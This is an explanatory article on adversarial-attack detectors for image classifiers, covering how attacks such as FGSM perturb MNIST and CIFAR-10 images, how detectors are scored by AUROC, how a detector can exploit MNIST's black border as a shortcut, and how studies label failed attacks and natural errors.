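# Shortcut learning in adversarial-attack detectors: background artefacts, failed attacks as training negatives, and how to check what a detector has learned

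## Adversarial examples, the detectors built to catch them, and how detectors are scored

An attack detector is a program that flags inputs to a machine-learning model that somebody has altered to make the model go wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes such as the ten digits. The model under attack is called the target classifier. The detector is a second model, or sometimes just a rule, that separately labels each input as attacked or not attacked. Researchers usually train it on examples of both kinds, and it can learn to recognise some by-product of the alteration instead of whatever makes the input fool the classifier. This is called shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an incidental pattern that predicts the labels in its training data.

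### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that alters the target classifier's prediction. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) also requires that a human could still take it for a valid input. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) gives a formal definition. If the classifier C assigns the label l to a natural input x, then an input x′ is an adversarial example if it is close to x and C(x′) ≠ l. The difference between x and x′ is the perturbation. When the classifier labels x correctly, the attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels x′ and fails if it still labels x′ correctly, however many pixels have changed.

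Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack because the direction of the change matters more than its size. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that classifiers get adversarial examples wrong far more often than noisy images, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial perturbation.

Three distances are commonly used to measure how close two images are. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, the L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two images when each is treated as a list of numbers, and the L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ. Under L∞, the attacker can change every pixel, but each by no more than a budget, written ε (epsilon). On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, ε = 0.1 allows each pixel to become lighter or darker by up to a tenth of the full range.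 Some papers use a scale of 0 to 255 instead, on which a budget of 4 is equivalent to about 0.016.

Much of the evidence on detectors comes from two collections of small images. MNIST holds 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels (784 numbers), with a light stroke on a black background. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as trucks, each 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel (3,072 numbers). MNIST is easier to classify. Carlini and Wagner trained classifiers that reached 99.4% accuracy on it and 91.5% on CIFAR-10. They caution against testing a defence on MNIST alone, because its security properties seem to differ from those of CIFAR-10.

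### How the attacks work

The simplest widely used attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and θ the classifier's parameters, which stay fixed. J is the loss, which training reduces and which is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓ J holds one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function replaces each number with +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is exactly zero), and multiplying by ε sets how far each pixel moves. With ε = 0.1, a pixel at 0.50 moves to 0.60 if brightening it raises the loss, and to 0.40 if darkening it does.

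Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect of such small steps to the roughly linear behaviour of neural networks. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, with ε = 0.1 and an assumed m of 0.05, the sum rises by 3.92, although each pixel changes by only 0.1. Random noise has no such effect because shifts with and against the weights cancel on average.

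In their experiments on MNIST, with ε = 0.25, the attack gave a shallow classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a deeper network, called a maxout network, an error rate of 89.4%. A budget of 0.25 is large, but MNIST pixels are close to either "ink" or "no ink", and people can still read the altered digits easily.

Later attacks vary the search:

- The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues repeats the FGSM step many times at a smaller size, clipping the result after each step so that no pixel strays more than ε from its original value.
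- Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a standard test of robustness, is the same procedure begun from random points inside the allowed region.
- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, has no fixed budget: it treats the classifier as linear near the current image, takes the shortest step to the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the label changes.
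- The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also looks for the smallest sufficient change, by minimising the perturbation's size plus a penalty that stays positive until the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants.
- The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, alters a few influential pixels, possibly by a lot, and leaves the rest alone.

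Attacks differ considerably in the size of their perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool's average perturbation was about a fifth the size of FGSM's when the FGSM budget was just high enough to fool the classifier on 90% of images. JSMA succeeded in 97.10% of cases on MNIST and changed 4.02% of the input on average, or about 32 of 784 pixels.

The attacks also differ in how often they fail. FGSM takes one step and stops, whether or not the label has changed. DeepFool checks the label after every step and continues if it has not changed. Carlini and Wagner adjust the weight of their penalty until the attack works, and report success on every image they tried.

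### Training a detector

Efforts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had mostly disappointing results, and by 2017 several groups had turned to detecting the examples instead. A detector lets a system fall back on something safer, such as asking a person to take over, even though it does not recover the correct label.

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, set out what has become the standard recipe:

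1. Train the classifier on ordinary images and freeze its weights.
2. Run an attack against it on every training image, which yields one attacked copy per original.
3. Label the originals 0 and the attacked copies 1.
4. Train a small network to predict that label from the classifier's inner activations.

Activations are the numbers that one layer of the classifier passes to the next as it processes an image. Metzen and colleagues attached their detector as a side branch at one layer, so it received that layer's activations instead of the raw pixels. The detector outputs a number between 0 and 1, read as the probability that the input is adversarial. It processes each image separately and never compares an attacked copy with its original.

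The CIFAR-10 experiment used 45,000 training images, an attacked copy of each, and a 32-layer classifier that was right on 91.3% of clean test images. The budgets for FGSM and the L∞ form of BIM ranged from 1 to 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, too small for a person to notice. On new images under the same attack as in training, the detector was right more than 80% of the time for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% of the time for attacks that pushed it below 10%. The detector worked best when attached to a middle layer for FGSM and BIM, and to a later one for DeepFool.

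Other groups kept the labels but used different detector designs, two of which Carlini and Wagner describe. Gong and colleagues trained a separate network on the images, while Grosse and colleagues retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. Work of this kind continues. *GraphRectify* (2026) concerns moving a detector from one network to another, and *Learning to Verify* (2026) proposes a new way to train one.

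The recipe's third step labels every attacked copy 1 without checking whether the attack changed the classifier's answer. Yet Kurakin and colleagues state that none of the methods they describe guarantees a misclassification. In the maxout experiment of Goodfellow and colleagues, the classifier still labelled about one attacked image in ten correctly. Failures can be much more common. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM with a small budget only halved the classifier's accuracy, and that raising the budget to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale made little further difference. A detector trained on those copies would learn to flag many images that the classifier classifies correctly.

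### Scoring a detector

An input the detector should flag is a positive, and one it should pass is a negative. (Some authors number the classes the other way round, as Gong and colleagues did in giving natural images the label 1.) A detector's true positive rate is the share of positives it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of negatives it flags.

Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose four attacked images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four clean ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags three of the four attacked images and one of the four clean ones, for a true positive rate of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.25. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm, but the detector then catches only two attacks.

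Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUROC, summarises the curve in one number and equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with a tie counting as half. The example has 16 pairs of one attacked and one clean image. The attacked images with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 are each above all four clean images, the one at 0.6 is above three, and the one at 0.3 is above two. The attacked image therefore scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.81. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

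Some detectors have no score at all, only a yes or a no. Their AUROC follows from the two rates. Write t for the true positive rate and f for the false positive rate, and draw one positive and one negative at random:

- With probability t(1 − f), the rule flags the positive and passes the negative, which is a win.
- With probability tf + (1 − t)(1 − f), it treats both alike, which is a tie and counts half.
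- In the remaining cases it flags only the negative, which counts nothing.

Adding these up gives t(1 − f) + ½[tf + (1 − t)(1 − f)], and the products of t and f cancel, leaving

AUROC = (1 + t − f) / 2

The geometry of the curve gives the same result. A yes/no rule gives a single point (f, t) between the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) defines the curve by joining such points with straight lines, so the area under it is a sum of trapezoids, the method used in *Optimizing ROC Curves with a Sort-Based Surrogate Loss Function for Binary Classification* (2021). The two trapezoids here have areas ft/2 and (1 − f)(1 + t)/2, which add up to (1 + t − f)/2.

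The formula helps in comparing papers that report different measures. When Carlini and Wagner tested the detectors of Grosse and Gong on CIFAR-10, catching 70% of attacks meant wrongly flagging 40% of clean images. As a yes/no rule, that gives an AUROC of (1 + 0.7 − 0.4)/2 = 0.65, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Metzen and colleagues report accuracy on test sets that were half attacked and half clean images. Accuracy on such a set is the average of t and 1 − f, which is the same formula, so a detector with 85% accuracy has an AUROC of 0.85 as a yes/no rule. The detector's underlying scores may rank the images better than that.

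*Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) notes that the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) does not indicate which threshold to use, and that two classifiers with the same area may perform differently at the threshold that matters. Suppose one rule catches every attack but flags 20% of clean inputs, while another catches 80% of attacks and never raises a false alarm. Both have an AUROC of 0.9. Among 10,000 inputs of which ten are attacks, the first rule raises ten correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, while the second raises eight correct alarms and no false ones.

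The false positive rate and the AUROC also depend on which negatives the tester picked. If all the negatives are unaltered images, a detector can get a perfect score by flagging every altered image, whether or not the alteration fooled the classifier.

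## How a black background gives an attack away

On MNIST, a detector can get a perfect score without using any of the digit's pixels. The edges of a clean MNIST image are pure black, and the usual attacks slightly brighten some of the edge pixels. A rule that flags any brightness at the edges will therefore separate attacked images from clean ones, whether or not the target classifier misclassifies the attacked ones.

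### Artefacts and shortcuts

A dataset artefact is a pattern that comes from how people made a dataset, not from what they made it to study. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. The token is an artefact, and diagnosing pneumonia from it is a shortcut.

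A survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), formalises this. A feature is relevant if a model that solves the task in the intended way would use it, and a correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. A dataset may therefore contain an artefact that a particular model never uses, in which case that model has not taken the shortcut.

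Under this definition, a feature that predicts the label perfectly can still be spurious. Whether a feature is relevant depends on the task. The survey's running example is a classifier that should sort pictures of birds into landbirds and waterbirds by the bird's appearance. Water in the background is spurious for that task, but it would be relevant if the task were to sort the pictures by habitat. Similarly, brightness at the edge of a digit image is relevant to finding altered images but spurious for finding images that fool a classifier.

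Some spurious correlations exist in the world, like the one between waterbirds and water. Others come from how people collect the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. MNIST's black edge is the second kind, since nothing about handwriting requires it.

Shortcuts differ from ordinary overfitting, in which a model fits peculiarities of its training examples and does badly on new ones. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes, so it did very well on new images with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in other places. An overfitted network would have done badly even on new images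 with the same arrangement.

| The rule relies on | Training data | New data from the same source | Data made differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting features | works | fails | fails |
| Shortcut features | works | works | fails |
| Intended features | works | works | works |

The usual test of an attack detector covers only the first two columns. Researchers set aside some digits, run the same attack on them, and measure how well the detector separates the attacked versions from the originals. These digits have the same black edges as the training digits, so a detector that relies on the edges passes, even with a larger test set.

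### A detector based on rare patterns

This problem came to light through the best detector in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which describes images by a new set of directions, called components. The first component is the direction in which the images vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it. PCA turns an MNIST image into 784 coefficients, one per component, and the last of them measure patterns that hardly vary between clean images.

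Hendrycks and Gimpel computed the components from the training images. They then "whitened" each test image x, which means converting it to

Σ^(−1/2) Uᵀ x

The columns of U are the components, and Σ holds the variance of the training images along each one. Multiplying by Uᵀ gives the coefficients, and Σ^(−1/2) divides each coefficient by its standard deviation, so an unusual value stands out as much on a low-variance component as on a high-variance one. The detector's score is the variance of a single image's late coefficients, from the 700th onwards on MNIST and from the 2,500th of 3,072 on CIFAR-10.

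Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their detector on FGSM, with a step of 10/255, and on an iterative attack with steps of 1/255. Both attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, and they kept an attacked image only if the classifier gave that class a probability above 50%. Every positive in the test was therefore a successful attack. The AUROC for FGSM was 1 on all three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. For the iterative attack, it was 1 on MNIST, 0.928 on CIFAR-10 and 0.924 on Tiny-ImageNet.

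They concluded that adversarial images put abnormal weight on low-ranked principal components. On MNIST, every FGSM image scored more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average for clean images.

### Tracing the difference to the border

Carlini and Wagner repeated the MNIST experiment with their own attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. For each component, they averaged the coefficient's absolute value separately over natural and attacked images. The two averages did not differ for the early components but differed substantially for the late ones, as Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported. But Carlini and Wagner argued that such a large abnormality needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

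MNIST images have wide empty margins because of how the dataset was built. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019), which reconstructs the dataset from its source, reprints the original description of the process. The makers scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, then placed it in a 28 by 28 image with its centre of gravity in the middle. (Carlini and Wagner give the box as 24 by 24.) A 20 by 20 box covers 400 of the 784 pixels, so nearly half of every image is empty margin. The margin shifts a little from digit to digit, but *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) counts 65 pixels that are zero (black) in all 70,000 images.

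A pixel that never changes has no variance, and PCA puts directions without variance last. Carlini and Wagner found that the last 74 of the 784 components carry less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set, which is effectively zero. These components are concentrated on the border pixels. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector used the last 85 coefficients (the 700th to the 784th), which include these 74, so it was mostly measuring whether the border was still black.

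The gap is so large because whitening divides each coefficient by the standard deviation of the clean images along that component. If that standard deviation is 10⁻¹⁵ and an attack shifts an image by 0.04 along the component, the whitened coefficient is 0.04 / 10⁻¹⁵, or 4 × 10¹³. The coefficient is huge mainly because the standard deviation is tiny, and the change to the image is faint.

Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between attacked and natural images on CIFAR-10, whose photographs lack MNIST's black margin. They concluded that the difference on MNIST was an artefact of the dataset, not an intrinsic property of adversarial examples.

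That result does not fully contradict the high CIFAR-10 scores of Hendrycks and Gimpel, because the attacks differed greatly in size. Changing all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 10/255 gives an L2 distance of about 2.2. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average of only 0.169 against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, about a thirteenth as much. A large change to every pixel probably disturbs the fine patterns that the late components describe, even in a photograph. The border explains the perfect scores on MNIST, while on CIFAR-10 the detector seems to have detected large perturbations. Neither set of scores depends on anything an attack needs in order to succeed.

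### A detector with one threshold

A detector can exploit the border without PCA. It can average the brightness of the 65 pixels that are black in every MNIST image and flag any image whose average is above 0.025.

Now attack an image using FGSM with ε = 0.1 and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1, as attack code normally does. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) uses this same setting, among other budgets, for its MNIST experiments. Each background pixel starts at 0, and its new value depends on the sign of the gradient there:

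- If the gradient is positive, the pixel rises to 0.1.
- If the gradient is negative, the attack moves the pixel to −0.1 and clipping returns it to 0.
- If the gradient is exactly zero, the pixel stays at 0.

If a share p of the background pixels has a positive gradient, the background's average brightness after the attack is pε. If positive and negative signs are equally common, p is 0.5, and with ε = 0.1 the average rises from 0 to 0.05.

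Suppose the rule is tested on 1,000 clean MNIST images and an attacked copy of each. The clean images all have an average of exactly 0, so the rule flags none of them. The attacked images have averages scattered around 0.05. If the 65 signs were independent coin tosses, the standard deviation of these averages would be 0.1 × √(0.25/65), or about 0.006. The threshold would then be four standard deviations below 0.05, and the rule would miss about 3 attacked images in 100,000. It would most likely catch all 1,000, for a true positive rate of 1, a false positive rate of 0 and an AUROC of (1 + 1 − 0)/2 = 1.

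Gradients at neighbouring pixels may well be similar, which would make the averages vary more. But the threshold could be much lower, since any value above 0 still gives no false alarms on MNIST.

The rule requires no training and never runs the target classifier. If the attack failed on 400 of the 1,000 images, the rule would still flag all 1,000.

Clipping is essential to the arithmetic. Black is the bottom of the scale, so the upward changes survive and the downward ones disappear. On a uniform grey background at 0.5, half the pixels would move to 0.6 and half to 0.4, and the average would stay where it was. For a dark background of brightness b, with balanced signs, the average rises by (ε − b)/2 if b is less than ε, and otherwise not at all. With ε = 0.1, a background at 0.05 rises by 0.025 and one at 0.1 does not move. (A speckled pattern on smooth grey would still be easy to find with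 some other simple rule, but a photograph has texture of its own to hide it.)

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018), Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues built a detector nearly as simple and ran it on real attacks. They borrowed it from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. A fixed filter predicts each pixel from its eight neighbours, and the detector takes a weighted average of the differences between the predicted and actual values. They set the threshold at the highest average among 50,000 clean MNIST training images, and in their tests the detector never flagged a clean image.

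Against PGD on an ordinary classifier, the filter caught none of the attacked images at ε = 0.05, 52.9% at 0.10, 98.2% at 0.15 and all of them from 0.17 upwards. As a yes/no rule, it therefore has an AUROC of about 0.76 at ε = 0.10 and 0.99 at 0.15. The filter uses the whole image, and a rule aimed at the border should do better at small ε. The filter did much worse against attacks on a classifier trained on adversarial examples, catching only 4.7% at ε = 0.30. Schöttle and colleagues' preliminary tests suggest that those attacks change pixels more uniformly, which makes each pixel easier to predict from its neighbours.

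### Where the arithmetic fails

Balanced signs are an assumption, but there is reason to expect them in a fully connected network. Each pixel has its own weights in the first layer, and training adjusts each weight in proportion to the pixel's value. If a pixel is always 0, its weights keep their random initial values (or shrink towards zero, if the training method shrinks all weights), so the sign of the gradient at that pixel is also close to random. A convolutional network uses the same weights across the whole image, so this argument does not apply to it. Large black areas may also leave its units switched off, which makes the gradient there exactly zero.

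An imbalance between positive and negative gradients has little effect on the rule by itself. If only a tenth of the background pixels have a positive gradient, the background average after the attack is 0.01, and a threshold of 0.005 still separates attacked images from clean ones.

The border rule flags nothing when the gradient is zero everywhere. The gradient of the usual loss depends on the difference between the classifier's probabilities and the correct answer. When the classifier is right and extremely confident, the computer rounds its probability to 1, so the difference and the gradient both become 0. FGSM then leaves the image unchanged. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes a CIFAR-10 classifier whose gradient was zero at almost every position, which made PGD ineffective until the researchers rescaled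 the classifier's raw outputs. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that zero gradients are frequent in classifiers that read marks on ballots. In one pair of similar-looking marks, only one gave a zero gradient. The border rule would correctly pass unchanged copies, but a benchmark that labels every copy as attacked would count each one as a miss.

An attack confined to the digit also defeats the rule. The attacker multiplies the perturbation by a mask that is 0 at the border and 1 elsewhere, so the background average stays at 0 even when the classifier mislabels the image. Every attacked image then ties with every clean one, and the AUROC drops to 0.5. Carlini and Wagner suggest evading the PCA detector the same way, by leaving the border pixels unchanged.

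The rule would also flag clean images whose edges are not black. A digit scanned from slightly grey paper, with a background of 0.05, is above the threshold before anyone attacks it. Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same 28 by 28 format, has far fewer pixels than MNIST that stay the same in all or nearly all the images, according to *Model-based feature selection for neural networks* (2023). Because MNIST is unusually clean, some researchers have added noise to its clean images before testing a detector, as in *When Not to Classify* (2017).

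### Would a trained detector find the same rule?

A neural network could in principle learn a better rule than checking the border, but evidence from other tasks suggests that it often would not. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that training rewards any rule that predicts the labels, and that models tend to pick up a shortcut when it is easier to learn than the relevant features. A brightness threshold on a few fixed border pixels is very easy to learn.

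A classifier can learn a shortcut from a single pixel. Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, cite an experiment by Malhotra and colleagues, who added a noise pixel to each training image at a position that depended on the correct label. The classifier relied on that pixel's position more than on any other feature. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to make data useless for training, lists One-Pixel Shortcut, a technique that plants such pixels.

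None of this examines a trained attack detector directly. The closest evidence is that the Grosse and Gong detectors caught about 98% of attacks on MNIST but did very poorly against the same kind of attack on CIFAR-10. The border could explain this difference, but so could MNIST being easier in every way. A high score on MNIST therefore doesn't show which rule the detector uses.

### What the border check is good for

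Attacked MNIST digits really do have brighter borders, and Carlini and Wagner accept that the PCA detector catches an attacker who doesn't try to evade it. If a system received only MNIST-style images, and its attackers only ran standard attack code, a single threshold would detect the attacks effectively and with little computation.

The extra brightness in the border can be part of what causes the error. Eykholt and colleagues found that attacks on MNIST often changed background pixels, and that the classifier gave the correct label again once they removed those changes. About 82% of MNIST pixels are close to 0, so an attacker has a lot of background to change. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy under attack from 0% to 74.64%.

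This is the best argument for the border check, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. An attack works because of which pixels it brightens and how that pattern lines up with the classifier's weights. The border's average brightness doesn't capture the pattern, since shuffling the brightened pixels around the border would leave the average unchanged, even though the classifier may well return to the correct label. The rule therefore relies on an average that accompanies a working pattern but can just as easily occur without one.

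The two teams got opposite results when they tested the check against an attacker who knows about it. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried to make adversarial images that their own detector would pass. They added a penalty to the iterative attack that kept an image's score within one standard deviation of the average for clean images. The attack then produced no adversarial MNIST digits, and on CIFAR-10 it failed for 92% of the images. They took this as a sign that evasion is difficult, but acknowledged that future attacks might bypass any one of their detectors and proposed combining several.

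Carlini and Wagner succeeded by restricting the attack to the early components. The search method probably explains why this worked where another attack failed. After whitening, even a step of 1/255 in a dead pixel moves the score far outside the permitted range, so an attack that keeps trying such steps is penalised each time and makes no progress. Restricting the attack to the early components avoids that penalty. The failure of one search was therefore weak evidence that no evasive image existed. *GraphRectify* notes that attacks designed with the detector in mind have often bypassed other detectors that looked reliable against ordinary attacks, and it includes such attacks in its own evaluation.

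A near-perfect AUROC on MNIST, with unaltered images as the negatives, therefore supports only the claim that the detector can tell this attack's output from untouched MNIST digits. It gives no reason to expect the same performance on photographs or on digits scanned from grey paper, and it does not show whether the detector responds to anything that makes the classifier fail. It also does not show that a neural network was needed, since an average over 65 pixels can separate the two sets as well.

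## Altered or misclassified: two meanings of the label "adversarial"

Researchers mean two things by "adversarial". *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example by intent, as an input that somebody modified to make a classifier go wrong, even if the classifier still gets it right. The usual definition, such as Carlini and Wagner's, is by outcome and requires the change to alter the classifier's answer. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) and *GAT* (2019) also require the original answer to have been right. A failed attack is adversarial by intent but not by outcome, so a detector that is perfect under one definition makes mistakes under the other.

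### The four combinations

An input is either altered or not, and the target classifier gets it either right or wrong. That gives four combinations:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Unaltered** | ordinary clean input | natural error |
| **Altered** | failed attack, or harmless noise | successful attack |

The textbook training set for a detector holds only two of them: clean inputs that the classifier gets right, labelled negative, and successful attacks, labelled positive. Every altered image in such a set is also misclassified, and every unaltered one is not. At least four rules therefore fit the labels perfectly, and they disagree only about the two missing kinds of input:

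| The detector flags an input if it is | Clean, right | Successful attack | Failed attack | Natural error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| altered | pass | flag | flag | pass |
| misclassified | pass | flag | pass | flag |
| altered and misclassified | pass | flag | pass | pass |
| altered or misclassified | pass | flag | flag | flag |

More data of the same two kinds would not help distinguish between these rules. A detector has no direct access to either property, so it has to use signs of them, such as a brightened border on MNIST images for alteration or low confidence for misclassification.

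Only the missing kinds of input can separate the rules. Adding failed attacks to the training set as negatives rules out flagging everything altered, and adding natural errors as negatives rules out flagging everything misclassified. With both added, "altered and misclassified" is the only rule in the table that still fits the labels.

The standard recipe, from Metzen and colleagues, counts failed attacks as positives too, so the label strictly means "altered". *GraphRectify* still trains its detectors this way. The classifiers in its experiments got 85% of clean test images right on average, and about 9% of attacked ones. On a test set with those proportions and the same labels, a detector that flagged exactly the altered images would have an AUROC of 1. A detector that flagged exactly the misclassified images would catch 91% of the positives and flag 15% of the negatives, for an AUROC of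 (1 + 0.91 − 0.15)/2 = 0.88. Its score would be lower because it flagged clean images that the classifier got wrong and missed attacked images that the classifier got right.

### What studies do with failed attacks

Steinberg and Munro (2021), in *Measuring the Contribution of Multiple Model Representations in Detecting Adversarial Instances*, labelled altered images as adversarial even when the attack had failed. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier using the 9,195 test images it classified correctly. FGSM, with a budget of 3 on the 0-to-255 scale, failed on 21.13% of them, or about 1,943 images. BIM failed on 0.61% with the same budget, and the Carlini and Wagner attack failed on 0.07%. Steinberg and Munro acknowledged that including the failed attacks was a limitation. They presumed that it mattered little for BIM and for the Carlini and Wagner attack, but wrote that FGSM called for further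 study or a different approach. Training on such a set rewards a detector for responding to the alteration itself.

Other researchers filter out failed attacks, as Ko and Lim (2021) did on MNIST in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*. Their detector uses saliency maps, which show how fast the classifier's score for its chosen class would change with each pixel's brightness. For each class, they trained a small network to reproduce the saliency maps of clean images assigned to that class. The detector treats an image as suspect if the network reproduces its map badly. Because training used no attacked images, the filter affected only the test set. With ε = 0.1, the average AUROC was 0.958 for FGSM and 0.994 for PGD.

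Those scores may not hold for failed attacks. When an attack succeeds, the detector compares the saliency map with maps from the wrong class that the classifier picked. If the attack fails, it uses maps from the right class instead, and the saliency map may well look more normal. Filtering out failed attacks leaves this untested, and a detector trained on the filtered data could learn any of the four rules.

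Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*, replaced each failed attack with its clean original. Their detector took as input the output probabilities of two separately trained classifiers, on the theory that an attack would make the two disagree. To build the training set, they chose about half of 10,000 images to attack, picked one of the two classifiers as the target each time, and increased the distortion until that classifier made a mistake. If it never did, they used the unaltered image, labelled 0. This keeps harmless alterations from being labelled as attacks, but, like filtering out failed attacks, it leaves the training set with no altered images that the target still classifies correctly.

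The last of the four policies is to keep the altered image and label it negative. Only this policy penalises a detector for flagging a harmless alteration. *Learning to Verify* can have a similar effect without labelling failed attacks negative. It trains a second network, the verifier, to give the correct label even for attacked images. The detector's score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's answer. If an attack fails and the verifier also recognises the object, the score should be low and the image should pass. The experiments measure detection only on successful attacks, so they don't show how often this happens.

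The policy can change which detector looks better. Take the FGSM images of Steinberg and Munro: 9,195 clean images, about 7,252 successful attacks and 1,943 failed ones. Imagine one detector that flags exactly the altered images and another that flags exactly the misclassified ones. Their AUROCs as yes/no rules would be:

| Treatment of the failed attacks | Flags altered images | Flags misclassified images |
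|---|---|---|
| Kept as positives | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Filtered out | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Replaced by clean originals, as negatives | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Kept as negatives | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Filtering and replacement make the two detectors look equally good. Keeping the failures separates them, but even then the detector with the wrong rule scores about 0.9. The gap shrinks as the attack gets stronger. BIM left only about 56 failures, and with those every figure in the table would round to 1.00. A test with a very strong attack therefore gives almost no evidence about which rule a detector follows, unless the researchers add altered but harmless images from somewhere else. (Whether a trained detector learns the intended rule from failed attacks is a separate question.)

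### Natural errors

Natural errors get less attention. The classifier that Steinberg and Munro attacked misclassified 805 of the 10,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 test images. They excluded these images from the detection experiment, both as images to attack and as clean examples. *Learning to Verify* likewise attacks only test images that the classifier first gets right.

This makes sense for measuring an attack, since the attack didn't cause mistakes that the classifier was already making. But a detector in use also receives inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. If ten of 10,000 inputs are attacks, a classifier like Steinberg and Munro's would make about 800 such mistakes. A detector that flags misclassified inputs would raise most of its alarms on these. The alarms would be useless for finding attackers, though someone worried about wrong answers might value them more than alarms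 on the ten attacks.

Monteiro and colleagues kept unaltered images that the classifiers got wrong and labelled them 0, meaning not adversarial. A detector that only predicts mistakes would score lower on their data, but perhaps not by much, because they drew the images from the classifiers' own training data, where mistakes are usually rare.

The choice of threshold can also turn natural errors into negatives. *Learning to Verify* sets its thresholds so that about 5% of clean images raise an alarm, and the clean images include ones that the classifier gets wrong. On STL-10, a photo dataset with relatively few labelled examples, the classifier is wrong on about 26% of clean test images. With alarms limited to about 5% of clean images, at least four in five of these errors must pass, however good the verifier is. The score measures support for the classifier's answer, but the threshold lets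 most unsupported answers on clean images pass.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2023) designed *AdvCheck* to catch both kinds of mistake. Their detector uses what they call the local gradient, which measures how strongly the classifier's score for its chosen class depends on the output of one layer. They trained the detector without any attacks, using clean images as negatives and, as positives, images to which they had added random noise until the classifier got them wrong. These data still cover only two of the four combinations, because every noisy image is both altered and misclassified.

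A further test provides evidence that the detector responds to mistakes. Chen and colleagues collected 500 unaltered CIFAR-10 training images that the classifier got wrong, and another 500 misclassified images with simulated weather. Their detector flagged up to 97% of them, while five other detectors averaged around 70%. A detector that flags only altered images would have missed the unaltered ones, so the result counts against that explanation. The detector could still be flagging anything altered as well as anything misclassified. Checking this would require altered images that the classifier still gets right, but the detection rate in *AdvCheck* counts only misclassified ones.

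### Catching attempts or catching wrong answers

Some operators have good reason to want every attempted attack flagged. Xu and colleagues give the example of an online malware classifier, where an attacker can keep submitting variants of a malicious program until one gets through. An operator who notices the failed variants can identify and block the sender before that happens. For this purpose, a failed attack is a useful positive, and flagging a natural error is a false alarm because nobody attacked anything.

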